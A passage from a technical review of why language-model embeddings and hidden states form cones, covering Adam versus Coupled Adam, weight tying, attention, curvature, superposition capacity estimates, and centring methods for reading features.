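Most language models are trained with a different optimiser, Adam. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, so parameters with small gradients take relatively larger steps. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first token is correct. The updates to their vectors are +0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, which add up to zero. If Adam divides them by 4, 2 and 1, they become +0.075h, −0.1h and −0.1h, which add up to −0.125h, so the mean of the three vectors moves by about −0.042h.

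In real models, the divisors depend on token frequency. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the running averages of squared gradients during training and found them roughly proportional to frequency, with an average R² of 0.85. The divisors 4, 2 and 1 would belong to tokens with frequencies in the ratio 16:4:1. If one token is 10,000 times as frequent as another, Adam divides its steps by a number 100 times as large.

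The shifts need not cancel over time, even though a rare token also takes enlarged steps toward h when it is the correct answer. At the start of training, the model gives each of V tokens a probability of about 1/V. If we ignore differences between contexts, a token with frequency f gets an average update proportional to (f − 1/V) times the mean hidden state. The few tokens with a frequency above 1/V therefore move toward the mean hidden state, and the many rarer tokens move away from it. Without scaling, these updates sum to zero. Adam makes them more equal in size, so the mean unembedding moves with the larger group, away from the mean hidden state. Once the unembeddings have a shared component, the prediction loss does not remove it, because softmax cancels its effect on the predictions.

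To test this explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk devised Coupled Adam, which uses the vocabulary-wide average of the squared gradients for every token. All token vectors then have the same divisors, and their updates again add up to zero. The other parameters still use ordinary Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect, with three runs for each smaller model and one for each larger model. Each table cell gives the value for Adam, then for Coupled Adam. Isotropy is the partition-function ratio estimated from eigenvectors, and the mean-to-length ratio is the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length.

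| Parameters | Training tokens | Isotropy | Mean-to-length ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5B | 0.31 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.01 | 3.14 → 3.12 |
| 125M | 20B | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.50 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.40 → 0.82 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
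| 2.6B | 210B | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

Coupled Adam removed most of the offset in every pair of models. The average cosine, roughly estimated by squaring the mean-to-length ratio, fell from about 0.67 to 0.001 in the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens. Both models in a pair learned from the same text, with the same rare tokens, so rare tokens alone are not enough to produce the cone. These comparisons are the best causal evidence for any of the five explanations.

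Coupled Adam lowered the loss by up to 0.06 in the small models, but raised it slightly in the larger models when they trained on about as much data as is efficient for their size. With four times as much data, it lowered the larger models' losses by 0.001 or 0.002, but these differences come from single runs and could easily be chance.

Plain gradient descent with momentum gave the result the derivation predicts. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used it for the token vectors of the 125M model, with 20 billion training tokens, and measured an isotropy of 0.98 and a mean-to-length ratio of 0.02. The loss was 3.00, between those of Adam and Coupled Adam. Another trial confirms that the isotropy score depends on vector length. When they made Coupled Adam's steps for the token vectors nearly six times as large, the vectors became several times longer and isotropy fell from 0.83 to 0.01. The vectors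 still didn't form much of a cone, since the mean-to-length ratio rose only from 0.03 to 0.06.

Some offset remained even with Coupled Adam, and it grew with model size and the amount of data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes the remaining offset, but they did not test this. Their derivation covers only the gradients from the table's use as an unembedding table. With weight tying, the same table also receives gradients from its use as an embedding table, and these need not add up to zero.

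The larger Pythia models are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk count them as support because they have separate embedding and unembedding tables and their vectors are evenly spread. But a separate unembedding table still receives all the output gradients, and the Pythia models were trained with Adam, so from the derivation we would expect an offset in their unembeddings. The offset appears only in the two smallest models. Adam's scaling allows the mean to move but doesn't determine how far, and the derivation doesn't explain why the distance should depend on model size.

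### Weight tying

An unembedding table gets a gradient for every token at every prediction, directly from the loss. A separate embedding table gets gradients only for tokens that occur in the input, and those gradients must first pass back through every layer.

Lopardo and colleagues measured how much token vectors changed during training in OLMo-1B, which has separate (untied) embedding and unembedding tables. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine between a token's current vector and its starting vector was 0.87 in the embedding table and 0.56 in the unembedding table. The embeddings had thus turned only about 30° from their random starting directions, while the unembeddings had turned about 56°. In Pythia-1B, the unembeddings changed even faster at the start, with cosines as low as 0.78 between consecutive checkpoints. Separate embedding tables may therefore look spherical partly because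 training has changed them so little.

In a tied model, both gradients act on the same table. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the two gradients separately for the first 1,000 steps. The output side contributed about 70% of the total gradient norm and the input side about 30%. This imbalance would explain why tied tables resemble unembedding tables.

They also changed the balance directly by multiplying the input gradients by 5 in a second training run. After 10,000 steps, they aligned each tied table with the tables of the untied model. With the multiplier, the cosine with the untied embeddings rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and the cosine with the untied unembeddings fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the expected direction, and other multipliers showed the same trend, but the changes were tiny for a fivefold intervention and each setting had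 only one run. The experiment supports a causal role for the gradients but doesn't show that they account for most of the resemblance.

Lopardo and colleagues compared tables with one another but did not measure cones. If a tied table takes the shape that a separate unembedding table would have had, tying gives the input side any cone the output side would have had, but does not create one. The large Gemma 3 models tie their tables but have low cosines. This fits that reading if separate unembeddings in those models would have been evenly spread, as the unembeddings in the larger Pythia models are.

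### Attention

Rare tokens can't fully explain cones in hidden states, because Godey and colleagues also found cones in models that read characters or bytes. CharacterBERT and one version of CANINE still predict words or pieces of words, so their output tables contain rare entries. ByT5, MANTa-LM and the other version of CANINE read and predict characters or bytes. If rare tokens caused the cone, these three should have had lower average cosines, but theirs seemed even higher.

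Godey and colleagues looked for the cause of the cone in attention. Each attention head computes a query q and a key k for every position. The score between positions i and j is qᵢ·kⱼ, divided by a constant, and a softmax over j turns the scores into weights. If the hidden states have a shared component, the queries and keys generally have one too. Godey and colleagues propose that this helps heads produce sharp attention, in which a few positions get most of the weight.

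The first experiment used an untrained layer with BERT's architecture. Its input was 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings, with the same vector b added to every embedding. A short b had little effect, but as b grew longer, the attention scores moved away from zero and attention became sharper. Whatever the length of b, the layer's outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than its inputs. This slight narrowing occurs before any training and could accumulate over many layers, so the architecture itself might produce some degree of cone.

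In versions of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models, saved at different points in training, the mean query and mean key gradually lined up in almost every head. They pointed in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. This is unlikely to be chance, since each head has 64 dimensions and the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.125. Attention became sharper in all layers over the same period, and training runs from other random starts gave similar results.

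The link between this drift and sharp attention is weaker than it looks. We can split each query and key into its mean and a remainder, q̄ + qᵢ′ and k̄ + kⱼ′. The score is then

qᵢ·kⱼ = q̄·k̄ + qᵢ′·k̄ + q̄·kⱼ′ + qᵢ′·kⱼ′

The first two terms are the same for every position j, so softmax cancels them. The product of the mean query and the mean key, which Godey and colleagues found growing in size during training, therefore has no direct effect on the attention weights. The mean key drops out entirely. The mean query matters only through q̄·kⱼ′, which favours the same keys for every query, as in an attention sink. (In models with rotary position encodings, such as Llama, the cancellation is not exact, because the encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.)

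An attention head's queries can also have a nonzero mean without any cone in the hidden states. BERT adds a learned bias to its queries, and this bias alone could produce this mean, q̄. So even if sharp attention benefits from a shared component in the queries, that component doesn't have to come from the hidden states. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

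Like ViT and MiT, the language model Pythia-410M counts against the word "inherent" in their title. It has attention sinks, an extreme form of sharp attention, but no strong cone in most of its layers. Training a transformer therefore often produces a cone, but not always.

### Frequent tokens and curvature

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from token frequency but focuses on frequent tokens. Its argument has four steps.

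1. In any small region of latent space, the vectors lie close to a smooth curved surface with few dimensions.
2. The vectors of frequent tokens stay close to a central point on that surface.
3. Near any point, a curved surface is almost flat. On a circle of radius 1, a point 0.1 along the curve is only 0.005 away from the tangent line. At a tenth of that distance along the curve, the gap is 100 times smaller.
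4. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for the matrix is proportional to that input. After centring, inputs from a nearly flat region lie almost entirely along the tangent directions, so training mostly changes how the matrix responds to those directions.

The effect may then reinforce itself. As the weights respond more strongly to the tangent directions, each layer adds more along them to the running total, and later gradients follow them more closely. Attention could amplify the difference, because its scores multiply two such vectors. If the distance along the surface is t, the part of a score from the tangent directions scales with t², while the parts that involve curvature scale with t³ and t⁴.

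This theory explains uneven variance, although the paper introduces anisotropy as a narrow cone. The argument concerns displacements from a central point, and Bernas and colleagues subtract the mean before measuring anything. The theory therefore does not explain why the mean would be offset from the origin.

To check the second step, they followed each token's embedding through successive saved versions of a model and measured its average distance from its mean position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In EuroBERT, a family of multilingual models that fill in missing words, the correlation was about −0.2 in the smaller model and +0.1 in the larger one.

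The paper also relies on earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors, but the experiments with Coupled Adam suggest that this depends on the optimiser. In the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between vector length and token frequency was −0.66 with ordinary Adam and +0.77 with Coupled Adam. Adam's enlarged steps for rare tokens could therefore cause part of the frequency effect that the theory relies on.

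The main experiment tests the fourth step in ten models, including EuroBERT, OLMo-1B, three Pythia models and two SmolLM2 models. For selected tokens and layers, Bernas and colleagues collected hidden states from the first 30% of training, centred them, and used the few directions with the most variance as a proxy for the tangent directions. They then compared the gradient's energy (its squared size per dimension) along these directions with its energy along an equal number of perpendicular directions.

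Early in training, the tangent directions usually had much more energy, often by a factor of ten or more. At the input to the middle layer, the ratio was 21 in the larger EuroBERT, 59 in OLMo-1B and 66 in ModernCamemBERT, a French model. In the last 30% of training, it fell to 2.3 in EuroBERT and 22 in OLMo-1B but rose to 337 in ModernCamemBERT. At the last layer of the smaller EuroBERT, the ratio in this late period was 1.7, not clearly above the ratio for random directions.

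A high ratio is only weak evidence for the role of curvature, because it largely follows from how the test works. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of error vectors, each multiplied by an input. Even if the errors were random, the gradient's expected energy along any direction would be proportional to how much the inputs vary along it. Bernas and colleagues chose the directions with the most variance, so a high ratio would be likely on a flat surface too. The results still show that gradients concentrate on directions that already dominate, which the feedback loop requires.

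A second test removed the tangent directions from the gradient and used a version of IsoScore to measure how much more evenly the rest was spread across directions. Removing them usually increased evenness more than removing the same number of other directions. Late in training, however, it made the gradient at the last layer less even, by 2.5% in Pythia-160M and 2.8% in Pythia-410M. Bernas and colleagues argue that the early results matter most because representations take shape early. That is plausible, but they did not test whether changing the early gradients would change the final shape.

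The paper attributes EuroBERT's weak results to its training, which hides half of the tokens and balances the languages in the data. The first explanation is doubtful because ModernCamemBERT also learns by filling in missing words and has some of the highest ratios. The balanced data is a more plausible explanation because it directly reduces the frequency differences that the theory depends on.

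### Which explanations compete

Rare tokens, the optimiser and weight tying are mostly compatible explanations for the cone in the token tables. They differ only on which causes are sufficient to produce it. The models trained with Coupled Adam still had rare tokens and tied tables but lost most of the offset, so Adam's separate scaling for each token was necessary for most of it. It is not yet known whether tying causes the rest, but training a model with Coupled Adam and separate tables could help to settle this.

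The cones in hidden states need a different explanation. Qwen3 8B's embedding table is nearly spherical, so most of the cone in its hidden states must arise inside the network. An offset in the unembeddings would not directly produce this cone either, because the loss moves the final hidden state in the direction uₜ − Σpᵢuᵢ, where any component shared by all unembeddings cancels out.

The attention and curvature explanations both apply inside the network, and both could be right about the same layer, because one concerns the offset and the other the variance. Both could apply to Qwen3 8B, which has a large offset and very uneven variance, although massive activations may account for much of the variance.

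Neither explanation has a test comparable to Coupled Adam, in which researchers removed the proposed cause during training and most of the cone disappeared. One such test for attention would be to give each head a learned query bias, penalise the shared component of the hidden states, and see whether attention still becomes sharp. If it did, the cone would be a by-product of training that sharp attention does not require.

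## How many feature directions fit, and whether a cone leaves fewer

Language models appear to store features in superposition, with more features than dimensions. As Guha notes, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose latent space has far fewer dimensions. Whether a cone is a defect depends on how so many features fit in one space and whether a shared component leaves less room for them.

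### Superposition and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in small networks whose features they chose (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). Each input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx, where each column of W is the direction of one feature. It then reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on more important features.

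With two dimensions, the network stores more of its five features as they become sparser. If all five are always active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

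*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest example exactly, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. It reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are active, when they cancel to give h = 0. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing only f₁ and always estimating f₂ as 0 gives an expected squared error of p. For p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 if the features share the dimension and 0.05 if one is dropped. A purely linear readout does much worse than the ReLU readout, explaining only half of each feature's variance however rare the features are.

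In a larger space, every other active feature can interfere with the readout of a given feature. If s features are active with strength 1 and their directions are random in a d-dimensional space, the interference has a standard deviation of √(s/d). For 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.11, well below the signal of 1. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove most of this interference, but it also slightly weakens the true signals.

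These results come from toy networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are weak evidence for it, because such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

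The usual estimate comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which says that a set of points can be mapped into far fewer dimensions with little change in the distances between them. Applied to k perpendicular vectors of length 1, it guarantees k directions in d dimensions whose cosines all lie within ±ε, provided that

k ≤ exp(dε²/C)

where the constant C depends on the proof. Random directions show where the exponential comes from, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use them in this way. If every coordinate is randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, the chance that a given pair has a cosine beyond ±ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is below k²exp(−dε²/2). This is at most 1 when k ≤ exp(dε²/4), so some draw has no bad pairs at all.

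Guha applied the lemma to Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096 and ε = 0.0645 from the model's embedding table, which makes dε² about 17. With C = 8, from a published proof, the lemma guarantees only 8 directions. Guha then generated 1,000 random sets of vectors for each combination of k and d, and kept the set whose largest cosine was smallest. These results fit the same formula with C ≈ 3.029, which gives 277 directions for Llama 2 7B. Since the model has 32,000 tokens, Guha concluded that training packs vectors far more tightly than chance.

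To measure how tightly vectors can be packed, Guha started from random vectors and adjusted them to reduce the sum of their cosines raised to a power between 40 and 60. With such a high power, nearly the whole sum comes from the closest pairs. The experiments used 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions. A formula with k/d in place of k described the results well:

k ≤ d·exp(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.293

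The new formula's average error was 8%, compared with 975% for the old formula with a refitted constant. It also correctly gives d at ε = 0, where the directions must be exactly perpendicular, while the old formula gives 1. A fuller version with four fitted constants lowered the average error to 5%.

| Formula | Source of the constants | Directions for Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| exp(dε²/8) | proof | 8 |
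| exp(dε²/3.029) | random vectors | 277 |
| d·exp(dε²/1.293) | optimised vectors | 2.2 billion |
| Version with four constants | optimised vectors | 40 million |

The two formulas for optimised vectors nearly agree on the data but differ 54-fold for Llama 2 7B, because this case is far outside the range of the data. Both formulas give a largest cosine of about 0.025 for 32,000 optimised vectors in 4,096 dimensions. An ε of 0.0645 is far larger than any Guha tested at that width, and 40 million vectors is 1,250 times the largest set tested.

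None of the four numbers is an upper limit, although Guha uses them as one. The lemma gives a minimum number of directions that fit, and 277 is not the most, since 4,096 directions fit with no overlap. The formula for optimised vectors describes what one search procedure found, and other arrangements fit far more. In 1997, Calderbank, Cameron, Kantor and Seidel published one with 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions and every cosine within ±1/64, whereas Guha's one-parameter formula gives about 8,900 for ε = 1/64.

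### Whether the embedding table shows tight packing

The conclusion that training beats chance rests on a comparison of two different quantities. Guha's ε is the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, whereas the formulas use the largest cosine between any pair. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Llama 2 7B's vocabulary has half a billion pairs of tokens, so roughly 12 million of them would have a cosine above Guha's ε of 0.0645. The table therefore does not contain 32,000 directions whose pairwise cosines all lie within ±0.0645, which the formula would require.

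Compared with random directions on the same measures, Llama 2 7B's trained table is less orthogonal, so it gives no evidence that training packs vectors better than chance does. Guha's statistic is 0.031 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions and twice that for Llama 2 7B. The largest cosine among 32,000 random directions is about 0.09, and the table's largest must be higher, because its cosines are more widely spread and it has many near-duplicates.

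The calculation also gives a higher capacity to tables with more overlap. By the one-parameter formula, a table of random vectors, with a score of 0.031, would have a capacity of only 90,000 directions, while Llama 2 7B's less orthogonal table gets 2.2 billion. Guha considers capacity most useful for comparing models, but some comparisons are hard to believe. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have 8,192 dimensions, yet their ε values of 0.0996 and 0.0441 give them capacities of 8 × 10¹⁵ and 44 million, which would mean the older model has room for nearly 200 million times as many features. The formula requires the amount of overlap that a model can tolerate, but the cosines in a table only measure how much overlap there is.

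Guha's method also assumes that feature directions overlap about as much as token embeddings do. The argument is that both lie in the same space and the model's weights act on both through dot products. Guha calls this a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to doubt it. An embedding is probably a sum of features, so two tokens can overlap even if all the feature directions are perpendicular. If "cat" and "dog" each had ten such features of equal strength and shared only "animal", their cosine would be 0.1. A low cosine may also be left over from random initialization, as the slowly changing embeddings of the untied OLMo-1B suggest.

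### Reading many features at once

We could count the nearly orthogonal directions exactly and still not know how many features a model can use. Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities that researchers have called capacity. Some are counts of directions, and others are counts of features that can be recovered from the sum of their vectors, which is a harder requirement. For example, three directions in a plane are most spread out when they are 120° apart. If each represents a feature, any one feature can be read exactly when it is active alone. But if all three are active with equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an input with no features.

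Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a model needs to read k features when up to s are active at once. Each feature has a fixed probe, a vector whose dot product with the hidden state estimates the feature's strength. For a given accuracy, about s² log k dimensions are enough, and at least about (s²/log s)·log(k/s) are necessary. The number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number that can be active at once grows only roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions. A nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest combination of features needs only about s log(k/s) dimensions.

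This guarantee covers the worst case, in which the interference from all active features has the same sign. The construction would need more than 460,000 dimensions to read 100,000 features with 50 active and an error below 0.5. In typical cases, most of the interference cancels. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, a simple readout would mistake about 3 in a million inactive features for active ones. That is about one false alarm in every three hidden states for 100,000 features, but about 120 per hidden state for 40 million, more than the 50 features that are really active. So even if 40 million directions fit, simple readouts could not use them all at this level of sparsity.

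Optimising the arrangement of directions would hardly reduce typical interference compared with choosing them at random. For k directions in d dimensions, the average squared cosine over all pairs is at least (k − d)/(d(k − 1)), which is known as the Welch bound. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.000234, and the average for random directions is only 4% higher, at 0.000244. Optimisation can greatly reduce the largest cosine, as in Guha's experiments, but typical interference depends on the average.

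Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this geometry to explain why wider models predict better. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with some features more frequent than others, and controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. With weak superposition, most of the loss came from features the network had dropped, so it depended on how frequent those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference and fell in proportion to 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies.

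The same researchers examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token as a feature. The average squared cosine between unembeddings was roughly 1/d. After subtracting a part that does not depend on model size, they found that the loss fell as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. The similar scaling supports the idea that interference limits models, but as Shi and colleagues point out, it does not establish the mechanism, since wider models also tend to be deeper. It also does not show that training arranges directions especially well, because random vectors would have an average squared cosine of 1/d too.

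Computing with features takes more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise combinations, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both active". With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, the number of such outputs can grow only about as fast as d²/log d, where d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, this is about one to two million for 4,096 dimensions. The limit applies to networks flexible enough to handle every such list, so a network specialised for one list could do better.

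### The argument from cone to lost capacity

The case against cones usually takes this form:

1. Features need nearly orthogonal directions.
2. The vectors in a cone are not nearly orthogonal.
3. Therefore a cone holds fewer features.

Guha argues similarly about token tables, inferring from a high average cosine that a model does not use superposition in its embeddings, but leaves open whether such models use it for their features. However, features do not need nearly orthogonal directions, and the vectors in a cone are usually not feature directions.

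Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the probes of other features. Suppose two features in the plane have directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. The probes b₁ = (1, −1.33) and b₂ = (0, 1.67) read the two features without interference, because b₁·a₂ = 0 and b₂·a₁ = 0.

Garg and colleagues' proof extends this to far more features than dimensions. It starts with nearly orthogonal directions cᵢ of length 1 and adds the same perpendicular vector of length 3 to each. The new directions all have cosines of about 0.9 with one another. The original cᵢ still work as probes because they are nearly perpendicular to the added vector. However, each feature direction is now 3.2 times as long for the same signal. They also prove that if all feature directions and probes have lengths close to 1, accurate readouts do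 require different features to be nearly orthogonal.

Nearly orthogonal directions may not be desirable for related features. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align related features to share information between them. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, makes a similar point with the days of the week. Their order around a circle carries information that would be lost if each day had its own nearly orthogonal direction.

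The statement about vectors in a cone is true by definition, but most of the evidence for cones comes from hidden states. Each hidden state is a sum of many features, so the angle between two hidden states is weak evidence of the angles between their features.

Suppose a model has 100,000 features with perpendicular directions, and each hidden state contains a random 50 of them with strength 1. (Perpendicular directions would require at least 100,000 dimensions, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) Two hidden states share 50 × 50/100,000 = 0.025 features on average, so their average dot product is 0.025. Each has a squared length of 50, so their average cosine is 0.025/50 = 0.0005, which makes the cloud of hidden states practically spherical.

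Now add one more perpendicular feature that is always active, with strength 20. It adds 20² = 400 to every dot product and to every squared length, so the average cosine becomes

(400 + 0.025) / (400 + 50) ≈ 0.89

The hidden states now form a narrow cone, each about 19° from the axis. But the other 100,000 directions have not moved, so they are still perpendicular to one another, and each readout gives exactly the same value as before.

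The conclusion is almost the same in 4,096 dimensions, where the features must overlap. If the always-on feature has a random direction, it typically shifts another feature's readout by about 20/64 ≈ 0.3. That shift is the same for every text, so a constant bias can cancel it. The model could also keep the always-on direction perpendicular to all the others, leaving 4,095 dimensions for them.

A measure from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, puts a price on this. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it uses:

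Cᵢ = (vᵢ·vᵢ)² / Σⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5, and the five together use 2 dimensions. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. An always-on feature with a dimension to itself therefore uses 1 of 4,096 dimensions, or 0.02%. Guha's one-parameter formula is more sensitive to dimension, but losing one dimension lowers the count for Llama 2 7B by only about 0.3%.

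If the feature directions form a cone and active features have positive strengths, the hidden states also form a cone, and a narrower one, because the shared parts of the features add up while the rest partly cancels. With 50 active features built as in the proof above, the average cosine between hidden states would be about 0.998. Hidden states can therefore form a cone whether or not the feature directions do.

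A spherical cloud isn't good evidence of many features either. If a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states had exactly 4,096 perpendicular features, each with a random positive or negative strength drawn from the same bell curve, its hidden states would form a spherical cloud without any superposition.

### Sparse sums leave most of the space empty

The superposition hypothesis suggests that hidden states lie on parts of many subspaces, rather than forming a cone or a sphere. This follows if each hidden state is a sum of only a few features, none with a negative strength, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes. Hidden states with the same active features then lie in the subspace that those features' directions span. For example, in a three-dimensional space with eight features and two active at a time, the hidden states lie on parts of 28 planes through the origin, and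 the space between the planes is empty.

If 50 of 100,000 features are active at a time in a 4,096-dimensional space, there are about 10¹⁸⁵ possible sets of active features. Each set spans a subspace of only 50 dimensions, so together the subspaces have zero volume. Some researchers call this geometry "spiky". The average of two hidden states normally falls outside these subspaces, because it contains about 100 features at half strength. Measures based on the mean and covariance don't detect this structure, just as they don't detect tight clusters. A feature that is always active shifts all the subspaces by the same vector, which turns a spiky sphere into a spiky cone.

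In this idealised picture, the readout for a rare feature should be close to zero on most tokens, apart from interference. In practice, readouts are often clearly nonzero on most tokens, so either they mix several features or the features are less sparse than assumed.

### What does reduce capacity

A loss of rank reduces capacity directly. If the feature directions span only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, total capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, cannot exceed 100. Fifty active features would then produce interference with a standard deviation of √(50/100) ≈ 0.7, which is too close to the signal of 1 to read features reliably.

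Variance can be uneven without a loss of rank. Even in Qwen3 8B, where one or two principal components dominate, a probe can still read features in the other dimensions if their signals exceed the noise there. This is because variance along the dominant components does not affect a probe perpendicular to them.

Noise therefore matters more than the share of variance. Shi and colleagues point out that with unlimited precision, even a space of few dimensions could distinguish infinitely many messages, so any limit on the number depends on noise or rounding. This is relevant to cones because normalisation gives every vector about the same length. In the earlier example, the always-on feature accounts for 400 of the total squared length of 450. After normalisation, the other features have only a third of the strength they would have if the always-on feature were absent. Later layers can compensate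 with larger weights, but these would also amplify any noise that entered after normalisation.

Rounding would lose much information only if the cone were extremely narrow. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding typically changes a number by about 0.002. Suppose the shared component contributes 1.5 to every coordinate. If the remainders are a tenth as long as the shared component, the average cosine is 0.99, the remainders vary by about 0.15 per coordinate, and rounding is harmless. If they are a hundredth as long, the average cosine is 0.9999 and the rounding error is about 15% of the remainder.

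The original argument applies most closely when the token vectors form a cone, because the model compares hidden states with these vectors directly. In SmolLM2 135M, the average cosine between token embeddings is 0.45. If the vectors have equal lengths, the parts that distinguish the tokens have √0.55 ≈ 74% of the full length. Softmax cancels the shared part of the scores, so the model can still distinguish the tokens, but it needs longer vectors to produce the same differences in score.

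Interference is a bigger problem when a readout adds up many token vectors without correcting for the shared component. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlaps as the harmful kind, and in a cone nearly all overlaps are positive. Suppose all token vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with one another. If we add up 50 different tokens and take the dot product of the sum with each token's vector, a token that is present scores 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 and an absent one scores 5. A threshold of 5.5 separates the two cases. But in a sum of 60 tokens, absent tokens score 6, so the same threshold counts every token as present. Subtracting the mean token vector from each token's vector before taking its dot product with the sum solves this, because a present token then scores about 0.9 and an absent one about 0, however many tokens are in the sum.

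## Reading features from a cone-shaped space

A shared component occupies only one direction, so in principle researchers can read features just as well from a cone as from a sphere. In practice, some tools cancel the shared component automatically, while others need the vectors centred first. Uneven variance, which often accompanies a cone, causes further errors that centring does not fix.

### Cosine similarity and centring

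In the narrow cone described earlier (‖μ‖ = 10, r = 1), if the remainders are perpendicular to the shared component, the cosine between two vectors is

cos(h₁, h₂) = (100 + e₁·e₂) / 101

The product e₁·e₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the cosine ranges only from 0.98 for opposite remainders to 1 for identical ones. A search program that counted every cosine above 0.8 as a match would therefore match everything. Centring restores the full range from −1 to 1.

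The narrow range alone does not change which pair is the most similar, but remainders of unequal length can. Suppose text A has a remainder of length 1. Text B's remainder points the same way but is three times as long, and text C's has length 1 and is at a right angle to A's. The raw cosine is 0.982 between A and B and 0.990 between A and C, so the unrelated text looks closer. After centring, the cosines are 1 and 0. The reason is that in a narrow cone the raw cosine is approximately

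1 − ‖e₁ − e₂‖² / (2‖μ‖²)

It therefore ranks pairs by the distance between their remainders, while the centred cosine ranks them by angle.

Centring requires a decision about which vectors to average. Each layer needs its own mean, because Adler and colleagues found that GPT-2's mean vector grows elevenfold in length between its first and last layers. Vectors that form several groups are harder to centre. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that produce both text and images. In the middle layers of one of them, UniAR, random pairs of hidden states had an average cosine of 0.75 within text, 0.74 within images and 0.65 between text and images. After the researchers scaled all vectors to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean, these averages fell to 0.17, 0.16 and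 −0.17.

These are the values to expect when two groups share one centre. The text and image vectors keep small, equal offsets in opposite directions. Subtracting each group's own mean would bring all three averages to about zero, but it would also erase the difference between text and images, which is itself a feature.

### Removing components and whitening

Centring does not even out the variance, so Mu and Viswanath also deleted the top principal axes of their word vectors, about one for every hundred dimensions. From 300-dimensional vectors, they removed three axes for word2vec and two for GloVe. They compared the cosines between word vectors with human similarity ratings in seven datasets. The correlation with the ratings rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average over all 14. Performance on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" improved by only 0.4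 points. Solving an analogy already involves subtracting one word vector from another, which cancels the mean and part of the dominant components.

The top axes largely track word frequency, so deleting them helps a program that compares meanings but would spoil a study of how models represent frequency.

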